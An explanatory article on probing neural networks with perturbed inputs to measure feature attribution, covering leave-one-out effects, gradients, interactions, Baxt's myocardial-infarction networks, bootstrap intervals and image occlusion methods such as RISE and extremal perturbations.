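# Probing neural networks with test inputs to measure how inputs affect outputs

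## What a test input can show about a network

A neural network is a program that uses layers of simple arithmetic to turn a list of numbers into one or more output numbers. The list may hold the pixels of a photograph, the entries on a loan application or a sentence encoded as numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a mathematical function f that takes an input x with d parts and returns an output f(x), such as a score for an applicant's creditworthiness.

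Large networks have so many weights that reading them rarely tells anyone why a particular output came out as it did. But anyone who can run the network can run it again, on any input, as often as they like. A doctor cannot make a patient twenty years older to see whether the diagnosis changes. With a network that takes one edit and one more run. An input that an examiner chooses in order to learn how the network behaves, with no interest in the prediction for its own sake, is a test input, and a deliberate change to part of an input, made to measure the change in output, is a perturbation. (A language model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same input, so there the examiner has to repeat the run or compare probabilities.)

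Many methods built on this idea produce an attribution, a set of numbers that measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of the feature being studied. It uses a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause are implicitly comparing the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. For example, measuring how much a person's income contributed to an output requires choosing what to compare that income with.

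### Effects and slopes

The simplest attribution takes one part away at a time. The leave-one-out effect of part i is

f(x) − f(x with part i replaced),

with every other part left as it was. If a network scores an application at 0.90, and the score falls to 0.65 once the examiner swaps the applicant's income for some neutral figure, the leave-one-out effect of income is 0.25. A negative effect means that the part was holding the output down. With one fixed replacement for each part, an input of d parts costs d + 1 runs.

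The derivative of f with respect to part i looks similar to a perturbation measurement but takes less computation. It is the slope, or the rate at which the output changes when that part changes by a tiny amount. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that standard software computes the slopes for all d parts in a single backward pass through the network, whereas each perturbation needs a separate run.

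The two measures can disagree badly. Many networks pass their result through a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Take a network with a single input, income on a scale from 0 to 1, and let f(x) = σ(12x − 6). For an applicant at the top of the scale:

- the output is f(1) = σ(6) ≈ 0.9975
- with the income replaced by 0, the output is f(0) = σ(−6) ≈ 0.0025
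- the leave-one-out effect is therefore about 0.995
- the slope at x = 1 is 12 × 0.9975 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.03

Removing the applicant's whole income lowers the output by more than thirty times the 0.03 one would predict from the slope. The slope is 3 at x = 0.5, so nearly all of the rise happens in the middle of the scale. This applicant is well past the middle, in a range where the output barely changes with income, an effect called saturation.

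Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), shows the same gap with f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), where moving x from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.993 but the slope at 1 is 0.034. The slope can also be exactly 0, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a very common building block of networks, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, yet the slope at 2 is 0. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes the same problem in a hand-built network that reads sequences of symbols. Because the network's units were almost completely saturated, the method that multiplies each slope by the input value returned a heatmap of all zeros.

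Slopes can also overstate an input's effect. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit that outputs 0 until its input x reaches 10, and x − 10 after that. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01, so setting x to 0 lowers the output by only 0.01. But the slope there is 1, so multiplying the slope by the input gives x a contribution of 10.01.

The derivative correctly describes the effect of a small change, such as whether a slightly higher salary would help an applicant, but it poorly describes the effect of an input's absence. Integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, tries to fix this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplying by the distance. For the one-input income network above, with 0 as the baseline, this gives the full 0.995.

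### Two reasons to approve a loan

Leave-one-out effects can also be misleading, even in a very small network. Suppose a network approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has a high income, a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the applicant can't), or both, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). The input has only two parts, so an examiner can run all four cases.

| High income | Guarantor | Output |
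|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | no | 0 |

If an applicant has both an income and a guarantor, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1 − 1 = 0. Taken at face value, these zeros would mean that neither input contributed to the loan's approval, but removing both lowers the output to 0.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) illustrate the same case with questions to a person. Someone who knows logic will answer that "1 OR 1" is 1. If the first value is masked, they will still answer that "something OR 1" is 1, so the first value looks irrelevant, and by symmetry so does the second. Štrumbelj and Kononenko were criticizing two existing methods for explaining any classifier, one of which Kononenko had co-written.

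The cause of the trouble is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one part depends on the values of others. A high income is worth 1 to an applicant without a guarantor and 0 to an applicant with one. To put a size on it, write f(1,1) for the output with both parts present, f(1,0) with income alone, and so on:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

This sum, the interaction, is always 0 for a network that only adds up separate contributions from its parts. It is negative here because either part can substitute for the other. With AND in place of OR, the interaction is +1. Removing either part then makes the application fail, so each leave-one-out effect is 1, and the two effects add up to 2 even though the output never changes by more than 1.

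Real networks can contain an OR, since two ReLU-style steps are enough to build one. Shrikumar and colleagues show a small network whose output grows with the sum of its two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output. The slopes are also zero there, so using derivatives instead of leave-one-out doesn't help.

From a leave-one-out effect of 0, an examiner can therefore conclude that this output did not need that part, given all the others, but not that the network makes no use of it. To be sure of catching every interaction between presence and absence, the examiner has to try every combination, which takes 2^d runs for d parts: four for the loan, over a million for an input of twenty parts, and too many to run for a photograph.

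### What counts as removing a part

Removing an input means choosing a value to put in its place, called the replacement value, because a network built to take d numbers still needs d numbers. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats this as one of three choices that define a method. The other two are which output to watch and how to summarise the results. The paper uses these three choices to describe 26 published methods, many of which had seemed unrelated.

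Methods for removing part of an input range from simple to elaborate. Some replace the part with zeros or grey pixels. Others blur the picture, which Covert and colleagues do not count as full removal because a large shape, such as a mountain, remains visible. Other methods draw replacement values from the data and average the outputs. A few train a separate network for each set of parts, so the outputs no longer come from the network under study.

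The choice of test input can matter more than anything in the network. For example, the OR network approves an applicant with a high income and no guarantor, but rejects the same applicant without the high income.

- Replace it with "low", and the output drops from 1 to 0. The effect is 1.
- Suppose 60% of the bank's past applicants had high incomes. Draw replacements from all of them, and the output averages 0.6. The effect is 0.4.
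- Suppose that among past applicants without a guarantor the share was 90%. Draw only from those, and the output averages 0.9. The effect is 0.1.

The same network and applicant thus yield three effects, all correct. Sarpong and Commey note that drawing from everyone and drawing from matching cases are only sure to agree when the parts of the input are statistically independent, which they seldom are in real data. Drawing from everyone can also produce combinations that never occur, such as a retired five-year-old. The network's output may be arbitrary for an off-distribution input, which is one unlike anything in the training data. Drawing from matching cases avoids such inputs but requires estimating how the parts occur together, which is a hard statistical problem when there are many parts.

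The choice of output also affects what a test shows, but it is easier to overlook. If a bank approves every score above 0.5 and a perturbation takes an applicant from 0.95 to 0.55, the score falls by 0.40 but the decision stays the same. Most of the 26 methods measure the prediction for a single input. Others measure the loss, which is how far the prediction lies from the correct answer. Some of these average the loss over a whole dataset, which shows how much the network relies on a part in general, but not for any one applicant.

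The four runs in the table above support several summaries. Leave-one-out gives income and guarantor a score of 0 each. Adding a single part to an empty application gives them 1 each. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a part's effect over both orders of adding the two parts, which gives them ½ each. Other methods fit a simple linear model to the outputs, or give no scores and search for the smallest set of parts that keeps the output high. For this applicant, that set is either income alone or the guarantor alone.

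Štrumbelj and Kononenko's treatment of "1 OR 1" combines two of these choices. They replace a masked value with 0 and 1 equally often, so the expected output with both values masked is ¾, rather than the 0 that results from replacing both with 0. Knowing either value raises the output by ¼, to 1, and knowing both raises it by the same ¼. The interaction is therefore ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = −¼, compared with −1 when masked values are replaced with 0. They divide this interaction equally between the two values, so each is credited with ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛. The two credits add up to ¼, the difference between the expected output of ¾ and the actual output of 1.

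*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a longer version of their work, builds and compares more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices made in existing ones. It also traces these methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds two cases alike in every circumstance but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. Someone examining a network can create such pairs instead of having to look for them, as Mill did. But the created case depends on the replacement value, so a result like "income contributed 0.4" is not very informative without an account of how the 0.4 was obtained.

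Engineers had already encountered most of these issues. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position Paper* that explaining machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs influence its output. The field took shape in the 1970s and 1980s as computers became available. People use it on models of rivers, nuclear safety and economies, and the European Union requires it for policy assessment. The simplest method changes one factor at a time from a fixed starting point, and it misses interactions just as leave-one-out does. Variance-based methods vary all the inputs at once and divide the variance of the output among them. If high incomes and guarantors each occur in half of all applications, independently, the OR network's output has a variance of 3/16. Income alone accounts for a third of that, the guarantor for another third, and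 their interaction for the rest. Changing one factor at a time, starting from an applicant with both, would show no effect for either. Scholbeck and colleagues complain, with some justification, that machine-learning researchers reinvented several of these tools without crediting the older field.

### Finding out and checking

So far the examiner has been exploring what the network responds to by changing a part of the input and seeing how the output changes. No result is right or wrong, so if the guarantor has an effect of 0.3, the examiner records that as the finding.

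In a known-answer question, the examiner knows beforehand what the output, or the change in output, should be, and runs the network to check whether it matches. If the bank's policy is that a guarantor is enough, an application with a low income and a guarantor should be approved. If the policy gives no weight to the applicant's file number, changing that number should leave the output the same. The run itself may be identical to an exploratory one, but the examiner judges the result against a standard. Covert and colleagues' scheme includes a related distinction. A method that measures changes in the prediction needs only the network, while a method that measures changes in the loss also needs the true label, and only the loss can show whether a part of the input made the prediction more or less correct.

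When an exploratory result looks odd, the fault may lie in the network, in the attribution method or in the unnatural input that the perturbation created. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical check that told these apart. A wrong answer to a known-answer question about an ordinary application is much less ambiguous, but these questions cover fewer cases because somebody has to know the answers. A network can also give a right answer for a bad reason. For example, a network that approved everyone would pass the guarantor question, so the examiner also needs some applications that should be rejected.

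Both uses study only the network's behaviour, which cannot, even in principle, reveal how the network computes its outputs. Suppose h stands for high income and g for guarantor, each 1 or 0. One network might compute the larger of h and g, and another 1 − (1 − h)(1 − g). They agree on all four possible applications, so an examiner could not tell which was running from any number of real applications. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give equal attributions to two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs, since training can settle on either set of weights for reasons unrelated to the task. Derivatives meet this requirement because their values depend only on the function the network computes, even though software uses the network's internals to calculate them.

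If an examiner replaced both parts with their average, ½, the two loan networks would give different outputs, 0.5 and 0.75. But an applicant either has a guarantor or doesn't, so the bank will never receive this input.

A clean perturbation shows how much changing one part of the input, with the others fixed, changed the network's output. This is a causal claim about the network, but it is easy to mistake for one about the world. Sarpong and Commey cite published applied papers that treat an attribution as evidence of what matters in the underlying phenomenon, an inference that no standard method supports without strong extra assumptions. For example, a large effect for income shows that a network's loan score depends on income, but running the network again can't establish whether higher incomes cause people to repay their loans.

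## A heart-attack network probed one variable at a time

In the early 1990s William Baxt, an emergency physician, used perturbations to examine a network that diagnosed heart attacks. He had trained networks to recognise acute myocardial infarction, the death of heart muscle after a blocked artery cuts off its blood supply, in emergency department patients with chest pain. The inputs were facts a doctor could record at the bedside, including physical examination signs and readings from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. They did not include a blood test for heart damage, such as the troponin test used by the network in *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* (2026).

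In *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making*, Baxt (1990) worked from the records of 356 patients, 120 of whom had an infarction. He trained the network on a random half of each group and tested it on the other half. It correctly identified 92% of the patients with infarctions and 96% of those without. Because some infarctions are obvious from the ECG, he also removed every patient with such ECG evidence, and the network still identified 80% of the remaining infarctions.

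That paper could only compare the network with published figures for physicians. In 1991 Baxt compared a network with physicians on the same patients. He trained the network on 351 hospitalised patients with a high likelihood of infarction, then tested it on 331 consecutive patients with chest pain. The network's sensitivity, the share of infarctions it caught, was 97.2%, against 77.7% for the treating physicians. Its specificity, the share of patients without an infarction whom it cleared, was 96.2%, against 84.7% for the physicians.

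The published confidence intervals seem too narrow. The one for the network's specificity runs from 96.2% to 96.4%, but with at most 331 patients, chance alone would make it about four points wide. The gap in specificity is large enough that it would remain even with a wider interval. Baxt wanted a trial on more patients.

### Switching one finding

In 1992 Baxt measured how much the network's output depended on each finding, which accuracy figures don't show, using the records of 706 patients with chest pain. In his method, called differential network output analysis, he changed one finding in a patient's record, ran the network again and noted how far the output moved. A yes-or-no finding has only one possible replacement value, and switching it gives a leave-one-out effect, the output with the finding present minus the output with it absent. Changing each of 20 inputs once in all 706 records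 takes 14,120 extra runs.

The ECG findings strongly affected the output, as a cardiologist would expect. So did rales (crackling sounds in the lungs), syncope (fainting) and jugular venous distension (swollen neck veins). But a finding with a strong effect may help diagnose only a few patients. If only one patient in a hundred has swollen neck veins, the output can change sharply in response to them even though they contribute almost nothing to the network's accuracy.

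### Effects with two peaks

Baxt (1993), in *A neural network trained to identify the presence of myocardial infarction*, looked at how each input's effect varied from patient to patient. For 8 of the 20 inputs, the effects clustered around two values, so the same input could matter a great deal for one patient and much less for another.

A follow-up paper, Baxt (1994), examined the individual records to see what separated the two clusters. The values of the other inputs determined how much this input affected the output, which makes it an interaction.

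An average effect conceals this. The following numbers are invented, for 100 patients and a network that responds to rales:

| Rest of the record | Patients | Output without rales | Output with rales | Effect of rales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 70 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Borderline ECG | 30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The average effect is (70 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.60) / 100 ≈ 0.19, but no patient has an effect close to 0.19. For most patients rales barely matter, and for the rest they turn a probable "no" into a near-certain "yes". The average also depends on the mix of patients: with 30 normal ECGs and 70 borderline ones, it would be 0.43 for the same network. If rales raised the output by 0.30 in half the patients and lowered it by 0.30 in the other half, the average would be 0, and rales would look irrelevant.

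Two peaks do not necessarily mean that the network has learned a clinical combination. Suppose a network adds up the evidence into a score z and outputs the sigmoid σ(z), and rales always add 2 to z. Rales then raise the output by 0.46 for a patient who starts at z = −1, but by only 0.02 for one who starts at z = −6. Measuring the effect on z instead would give 2 for both patients.

Baxt's 1993 paper also has evidence that doesn't rely on the shape of the effects. He trained a linear network with the same number of inputs and tested both networks on the same 350 patterns. The linear network made 21 errors and the nonlinear one made 9, so letting a finding's effect vary improved the diagnosis, though the comparison can't show which combinations of findings were responsible.

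### Confidence intervals for an effect

These effects were measured in one trained network, and another training run might have produced different ones. *Improving the Accuracy of an Artificial Neural Network* (Baxt, 1992) compared a pair of differently trained networks with a single network that had the same training information. On 346 test patients, both systems detected 39 of the 40 infarctions, but the pair raised 5 false alarms and the single network raised 19.

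Baxt and White (1995), in *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects in a Network*, therefore put error bars on the effects. White was the econometrician Halbert White. Their tool, the bootstrap, estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample when only one sample exists. Dybowski and Roberts (2001), in *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, set out the general procedure for networks. Applied to the effect of one finding, it goes like this:

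1. From the N patients in the training set, draw N at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Train a new network on this sample.
3. Switch the finding in the patients' records, as before, and measure its average effect in the new network.
4. Repeat the first three steps B times, typically 25 to 200, to get effects e₁, …, e_B with mean ē.
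5. Compute the standard error, SE = √(Σ(e_b − ē)² / (B − 1)), and take ē ± 2 SE, roughly, as the 95% confidence interval.

If 100 retrained networks gave a mean effect of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.08 (invented numbers again), the interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.35. It excludes zero, which suggests that the average effect doesn't depend on a few patients. But the interval describes only the average, which doesn't fit any patient in the table above. An examiner who suspects that the distribution of effects has two peaks can bootstrap the effect separately for each group of patients.

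A variant called residual sampling keeps every patient's record fixed. It takes the first network's outputs, adds errors drawn at random from those the network made, and retrains on these altered outcomes. Dybowski and Roberts, citing Baxt and White, say this has the advantage of limiting the conclusions to observed records. But the method assumes that errors are independent of the inputs, which is hard to defend for a yes-or-no diagnosis because the possible errors depend on the output. When the output is 0.95, the error can only be 0.05 or −0.95, and when it is 0.5, the error can only be 0.5 or −0.5.

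Drawing new samples of patients captures the uncertainty about who happened to be in the training set. If each network also starts from fresh random weights, the interval includes the variation from those weights, which Dybowski and Roberts give as one reason the bootstrap has done better than a rival method based on derivatives. The interval does not include bias, meaning anything that pushes all the retrained networks in the same direction. According to *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (2024), such intervals require unbiased or consistent estimates, which networks do not generally provide.

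In one simulated scenario in *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (2024), with 20,000 to 100,000 data points, naive bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 14% to 25% of the time. Intervals from the paper's own method, which allows for bias, contained it 95% or 96% of the time. Both kinds of interval were for predictions, not for the effects of inputs, but an effect is a difference between two predictions, so there is little reason to expect intervals for effects to avoid the problem.

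White later returned to the problem with Jeffrey Racine. Their paper *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling* uses resampling to test whether inputs are irrelevant, individually or as a group. The group test suits pairs like the income and the guarantor in the loan example.

### Noise, curves and slopes

Ecologists had similar questions about their own networks, which predicted fish populations from habitats. In 2003 Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, using a network that predicted the density of brown trout redds, the nests where the fish spawn. Three of the methods (perturb, profile and partial derivatives) examine how a trained network responds to its inputs.

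The perturb method scores each input by adding random noise to it alone throughout the dataset and measuring how much the prediction error grows. *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy* added noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to each input in turn and reported the percentage rise in mean squared error. Unlike Baxt's method, this requires knowing the correct answers. In a network that only adds up weighted inputs, noise of variance s² on an input with weight w raises the expected squared error by w²s². An input with weight 2 therefore scores four times as high as one with weight 1 and the same as one with weight −2, so the score doesn't show whether increasing an input raises or lowers the output.

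The profile method, which Sovan Lek and colleagues developed in the mid-1990s, varies one input across its whole range while holding all the others at a fixed level. It repeats this at several levels, such as each input's minimum, median and maximum. This gives each input a set of curves, which can show a threshold or a peak that a single number would miss. As *Sensitivity analysis for a neural network* explains, curves that change shape from one level to another are a sign that inputs interact. They don't show which other input is responsible, because the others all change level together.

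The fixed levels can also create off-distribution inputs. In Baxt's setting, holding every other finding at its maximum would describe a patient with every symptom on the list. As a remedy, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, mention grouping similar records and using the centre of each group instead of the extremes, though the result then depends on how the records are grouped.

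The partial-derivatives method computes the slope of the output with respect to each input at every record in the dataset. Plotting an input's slopes against its value shows where its effect is positive or negative. Pizarroso and colleagues summarise each input's slopes by their mean, their standard deviation and the square root of their mean square. If an input's slope is 0.3 in half the records and −0.3 in the other half, its mean slope is 0 but the other two measures are both 0.3, so reporting all three reveals an effect that the mean alone would hide. For a yes-or-no finding, however, the slope describes the effect of a tiny change that can't occur, because the finding is either present or absent.

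Park and Lek (2016), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, used this method on a network that used four inputs to predict the number of fish species at 191 sites on French rivers. Distance from the river's source contributed more than 55%, altitude and forest cover 18% each, and urban area less than 8%. The slope for forest was positive up to about 40% cover and negative beyond that, which a single score would not have shown.

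Gevrey and colleagues judged partial derivatives the most useful method and the profile method second, because partial derivatives gave the most complete results. The perturb method ranked the inputs well but was not stable. This comparison couldn't establish which method was most accurate, because nobody knew the true contributions in the trout data. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) replied with simulated data in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*.

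### A discovery or an accident

Baxt reported in 1994 that several of the context-dependent effects differed from what doctors knew about predicting infarction. He suggested that the network might be accurate because it used relationships missing from accepted medical teaching. This is plausible for some of the findings, because rales and swollen neck veins can both be signs of heart failure, which a large infarction can cause.

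But a network can also learn an accidental pattern in its training data. In an invented example, 1,000 people arrive with chest pain, and 100 of them have infarctions. Rales occur in 20% of people with infarctions and 20% of those without, so they carry no information about infarction. The hospital admits anyone who has rales or looks gravely ill. With or without rales, 80% of the infarction patients and 10% of the others look gravely ill, but nobody records this impression. Among admitted patients, 10% of those with rales have an infarction (20 of 200), compared with 47% of those without (64 of 136). A network trained on these admissions would learn to associate rales with a lower chance of infarction. Switching the rales input on would lower its output by about 0.37, and that figure would correctly measure how the network responds to rales.

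Baxt trained his 1991 network on hospitalised patients, so selection of this kind could have affected it. Its success on consecutive emergency patients is some reassurance about its overall accuracy, but not about the effect of each input. A network can get most diagnoses right from the ECG and still show a misleading effect of rales on its output.

Correlated inputs create a similar problem. Park and Lek left farmland out of their fish network because it was strongly negatively correlated with forest, so the effect of "forest" may partly be an effect of farms. If two findings always occur together in the data, a network that uses only the first and a network that uses only the second will predict equally well but have different slopes. So slopes can depend on the training conditions even when the network predicts well, contrary to what Pizarroso and colleagues claim.

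More probing can't settle whether Baxt's network had found a real effect, because the same weights give the same outputs either way. The bootstrap helps a little, because an effect that rests on a coincidence in three or four patients will vary widely between samples and get a wide interval. But a hospital's admission habits affect every sample drawn from its records, so an effect that comes from them can have a narrow interval and look reliable.

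To decide, someone has to count how often patients with rales turn out to have infarctions, compared with patients whose records are otherwise alike, preferably using patients from other hospitals. The timing of the records matters too, since a finding written down after the diagnosis may simply reflect it. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* avoids this problem by making its prediction when the first blood results arrive, using only information available by then.

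## An image classifier with parts of the picture covered

Each of the 20 inputs to Baxt's network meant something to a doctor. An image classifier, which sorts photographs into classes such as "dog" or "car", has many more inputs, and a single one carries much less meaning. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives the network 150,528 inputs, and changing one of them hardly ever changes the output. Researchers therefore change many neighbouring pixels at once, usually by covering part of the picture.

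### Sliding a grey square

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) tests whether an image classifier recognises objects from the objects themselves or from their surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus had trained the classifier on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They cover one patch of a photograph with a grey square and run the network, then move the square by a fixed step and run it again, until the square has been everywhere. They then make a map whose colour at each point shows the probability the network assigns to the correct class when the square is there.

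These maps are easy to misread. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) points out that the colour at a region shows the result with that region hidden, so low values, rather than high ones, mark the parts that matter. Subtracting each value from the probability for the whole photograph gives the leave-one-out effect of the patch under the square.

Zeiler and Fergus also mapped the most probable label for each position of the covered patch. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer of the network responded to text on the bodywork, but covering a wheel had the largest effect on the output. A strong response inside the network is therefore a poor guide to what the output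 depends on. The classifier used the objects in these photographs, but three examples are too few to show how often it relies on the background.

The size of the square affects the map. In a later comparison, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a square of 64 by 64 pixels and moved it 8 pixels at a time. A 224-pixel photograph then has 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs, each hiding about 8% of the picture. If the network depends on a detail 10 pixels wide, the output drops wherever the square covers that detail, so the detail appears on the map as a blob roughly 55 pixels wide. A smaller square gives a sharper map, but it may hide too little to change the output. If it covers one of a dog's eyes, for example, the other eye, the nose and the fur are still visible.

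The map can miss redundant evidence at any reasonable square size. If a photograph contains two dogs far apart, and either is enough for the label "dog", the square never covers both. The output therefore barely changes, and the map is nearly blank. In the loan example, the income and the guarantor each had a leave-one-out effect of 0 for the same reason.

### Averaging random masks

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, hides many parts of the picture at once. It works as follows:

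1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and mark each cell "keep" (1) or "hide" (0) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid until it is slightly bigger than the photograph, blending the edges between cells, and cut out a photograph-sized piece at a random offset. This is the mask.
3. Multiply the photograph by the mask, which dims the hidden parts to zero, and record the probability of the class in question.
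4. Repeat with N masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another.
5. Average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to the probability it produced.

The score of pixel λ is then

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ),

where I is the photograph, Mᵢ is the i-th mask, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the average mask value, here ½. A mask that hides λ adds nothing to the sum. If the masks are strictly on or off, as Covert and colleagues show, the score is therefore the mean output over the masks that keep λ.

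This helps with the two dogs. Suppose each mask keeps or hides each dog whole, independently, and the output is 1 if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. Every mask that keeps the left dog gives an output of 1, so the left dog scores 1, and so does the right one. A patch of background scores ¾, the average over all four combinations. Both dogs now stand out, but the background scores ¾ even though it has no effect on the output, so only differences between scores within a map are meaningful.

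Petsiuk and colleagues used coarse cells for two reasons. Switching pixels independently would allow 2^50,176 different masks, far too many to sample well, and small scattered changes can greatly change a network's output for no visible reason. However, the maps lose detail because each cell is 32 pixels wide. RISE also needs thousands of runs per photograph, and its maps are sometimes noisy because they are based on a sample of masks.

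The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on a network whose weights are secret. In one example, a classifier gave the label "cow" to a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient region

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for the best mask instead of averaging random ones. For a chosen area a, say 10% of the picture, they look for

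m_a = argmax Φ(m ⊗ x), over smooth masks m that keep a fraction a of the picture.

Here Φ is the score for the correct class, before the network converts scores into probabilities, and m ⊗ x is the photograph x with everything outside the mask blurred. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi combined the score, the mask's size and its smoothness in a weighted sum. These quantities have no common unit, so the resulting mask depended on weights that nobody had a principled way to choose. Fixing the mask's area removes the need to choose these weights.

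The search starts from a mask that keeps everything and adjusts it over 1,600 steps, using the slope of the score with respect to each mask value. To hold the kept area at a fraction a of the picture, it sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and penalises their squared distance from a list of the same length, in which a fraction 1 − a of the entries are zeros and the rest, at the end, are ones. This penalty also pushes the mask towards dividing the picture cleanly into kept and hidden parts. Fong and colleagues run the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, then report the smallest area whose score matches that of the untouched photograph. They call the mask for that area an extremal perturbation.

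In principle, one such mask shows that no smaller mask reaches the same score. But a gradient-based search can miss the best mask, and this one tries only six areas. Unlike RISE, it also needs access to the network's weights.

Blurring all but about 15% of a photograph of a porcupine raised the score. Fong and colleagues also found that for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation photographs, the score rose steadily as the visible area grew towards the smallest sufficient one. They conclude that the network mostly adds up evidence. But a photograph whose smallest sufficient area is 5% or 10% passes this test automatically, because the list then has no two smaller areas to compare.

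For the photograph of two dogs, the search needs to keep only one, and which one may be due to chance. Fong and colleagues also describe a deletion version, which looks for the region whose blurring lowers the score most, and this region has to cover both dogs. The two maps would look quite different for the same network and photograph, because the first shows a region that is enough to produce the label, while the deletion map shows everything that must be blurred before the label fails.

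### What to put in the gap

The methods so far use grey, black or blur as the replacement value. Zhou and others (2014) used a patch of random pixels, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Each choice can distort the map in its own way:

- A black patch over a black sheep changes almost nothing, so the sheep looks unimportant however much the network depends on it.
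- A plain colour creates new edges. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may get the label "balloon".
- Blur avoids sharp edges but leaves the rough colours in place. Over a small area, a good classifier can often do without the missing detail, so the measured effect is too small.
- Random pixels hide the colours too, but they add a speckled texture that the photograph never had.

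Another option is to fill the covered part with realistic generated content. *GANMEX* (2020) trains a second network to produce realistic pictures of a different class and uses their pixel values as replacements. Combined with occlusion, this did best overall in the paper's retraining tests, ahead of replacing pixels with zeros. The result explains only why the classifier chose one label over another, such as "dog" over "cat". It also depends on what the second network generates. If that network replaces a dog's face with another dog's face, the measured effect is close to 0. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues object in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that examiners can't precisely control what they change when they use generated fillings.

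A photograph with a hole in it may also be unlike the images the network was trained on, so the output may fall even if the network hasn't lost evidence it needed. In *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks*, Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026) leave the picture uncovered. They reset the weights attached to one pixel to their values before training and measure how much the output changes. The picture stays natural, but the altered network is not one that training produced, so a similar problem now applies to the network instead of the input. They tested this method only on small networks with 28-by-28 greyscale images.

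### Scoring a map by deleting pixels

One common test for choosing among several maps of the same photograph is the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point on the map falls inside the object. On one standard set of photographs, extremal perturbations scored 88.0% and RISE 86.9%, but always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.6%. The test is also valid only if the network uses the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cars by the road beneath them, where a correct map would lose points because it would highlight the road.

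They therefore proposed two scores that don't involve human judgement. For the deletion score, they remove pixels a few at a time, from most to least important according to the map, and run the network after each step. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the probability falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 while the first fifth of the pixels is removed, the area is 0.1. Lower is better, because the probability should fall quickly if the map ranks the important pixels first. For the insertion score, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

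For the ResNet50 network on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues report:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the network's activations and gradients, while LIME fits a simple linear surrogate model to the network's outputs.

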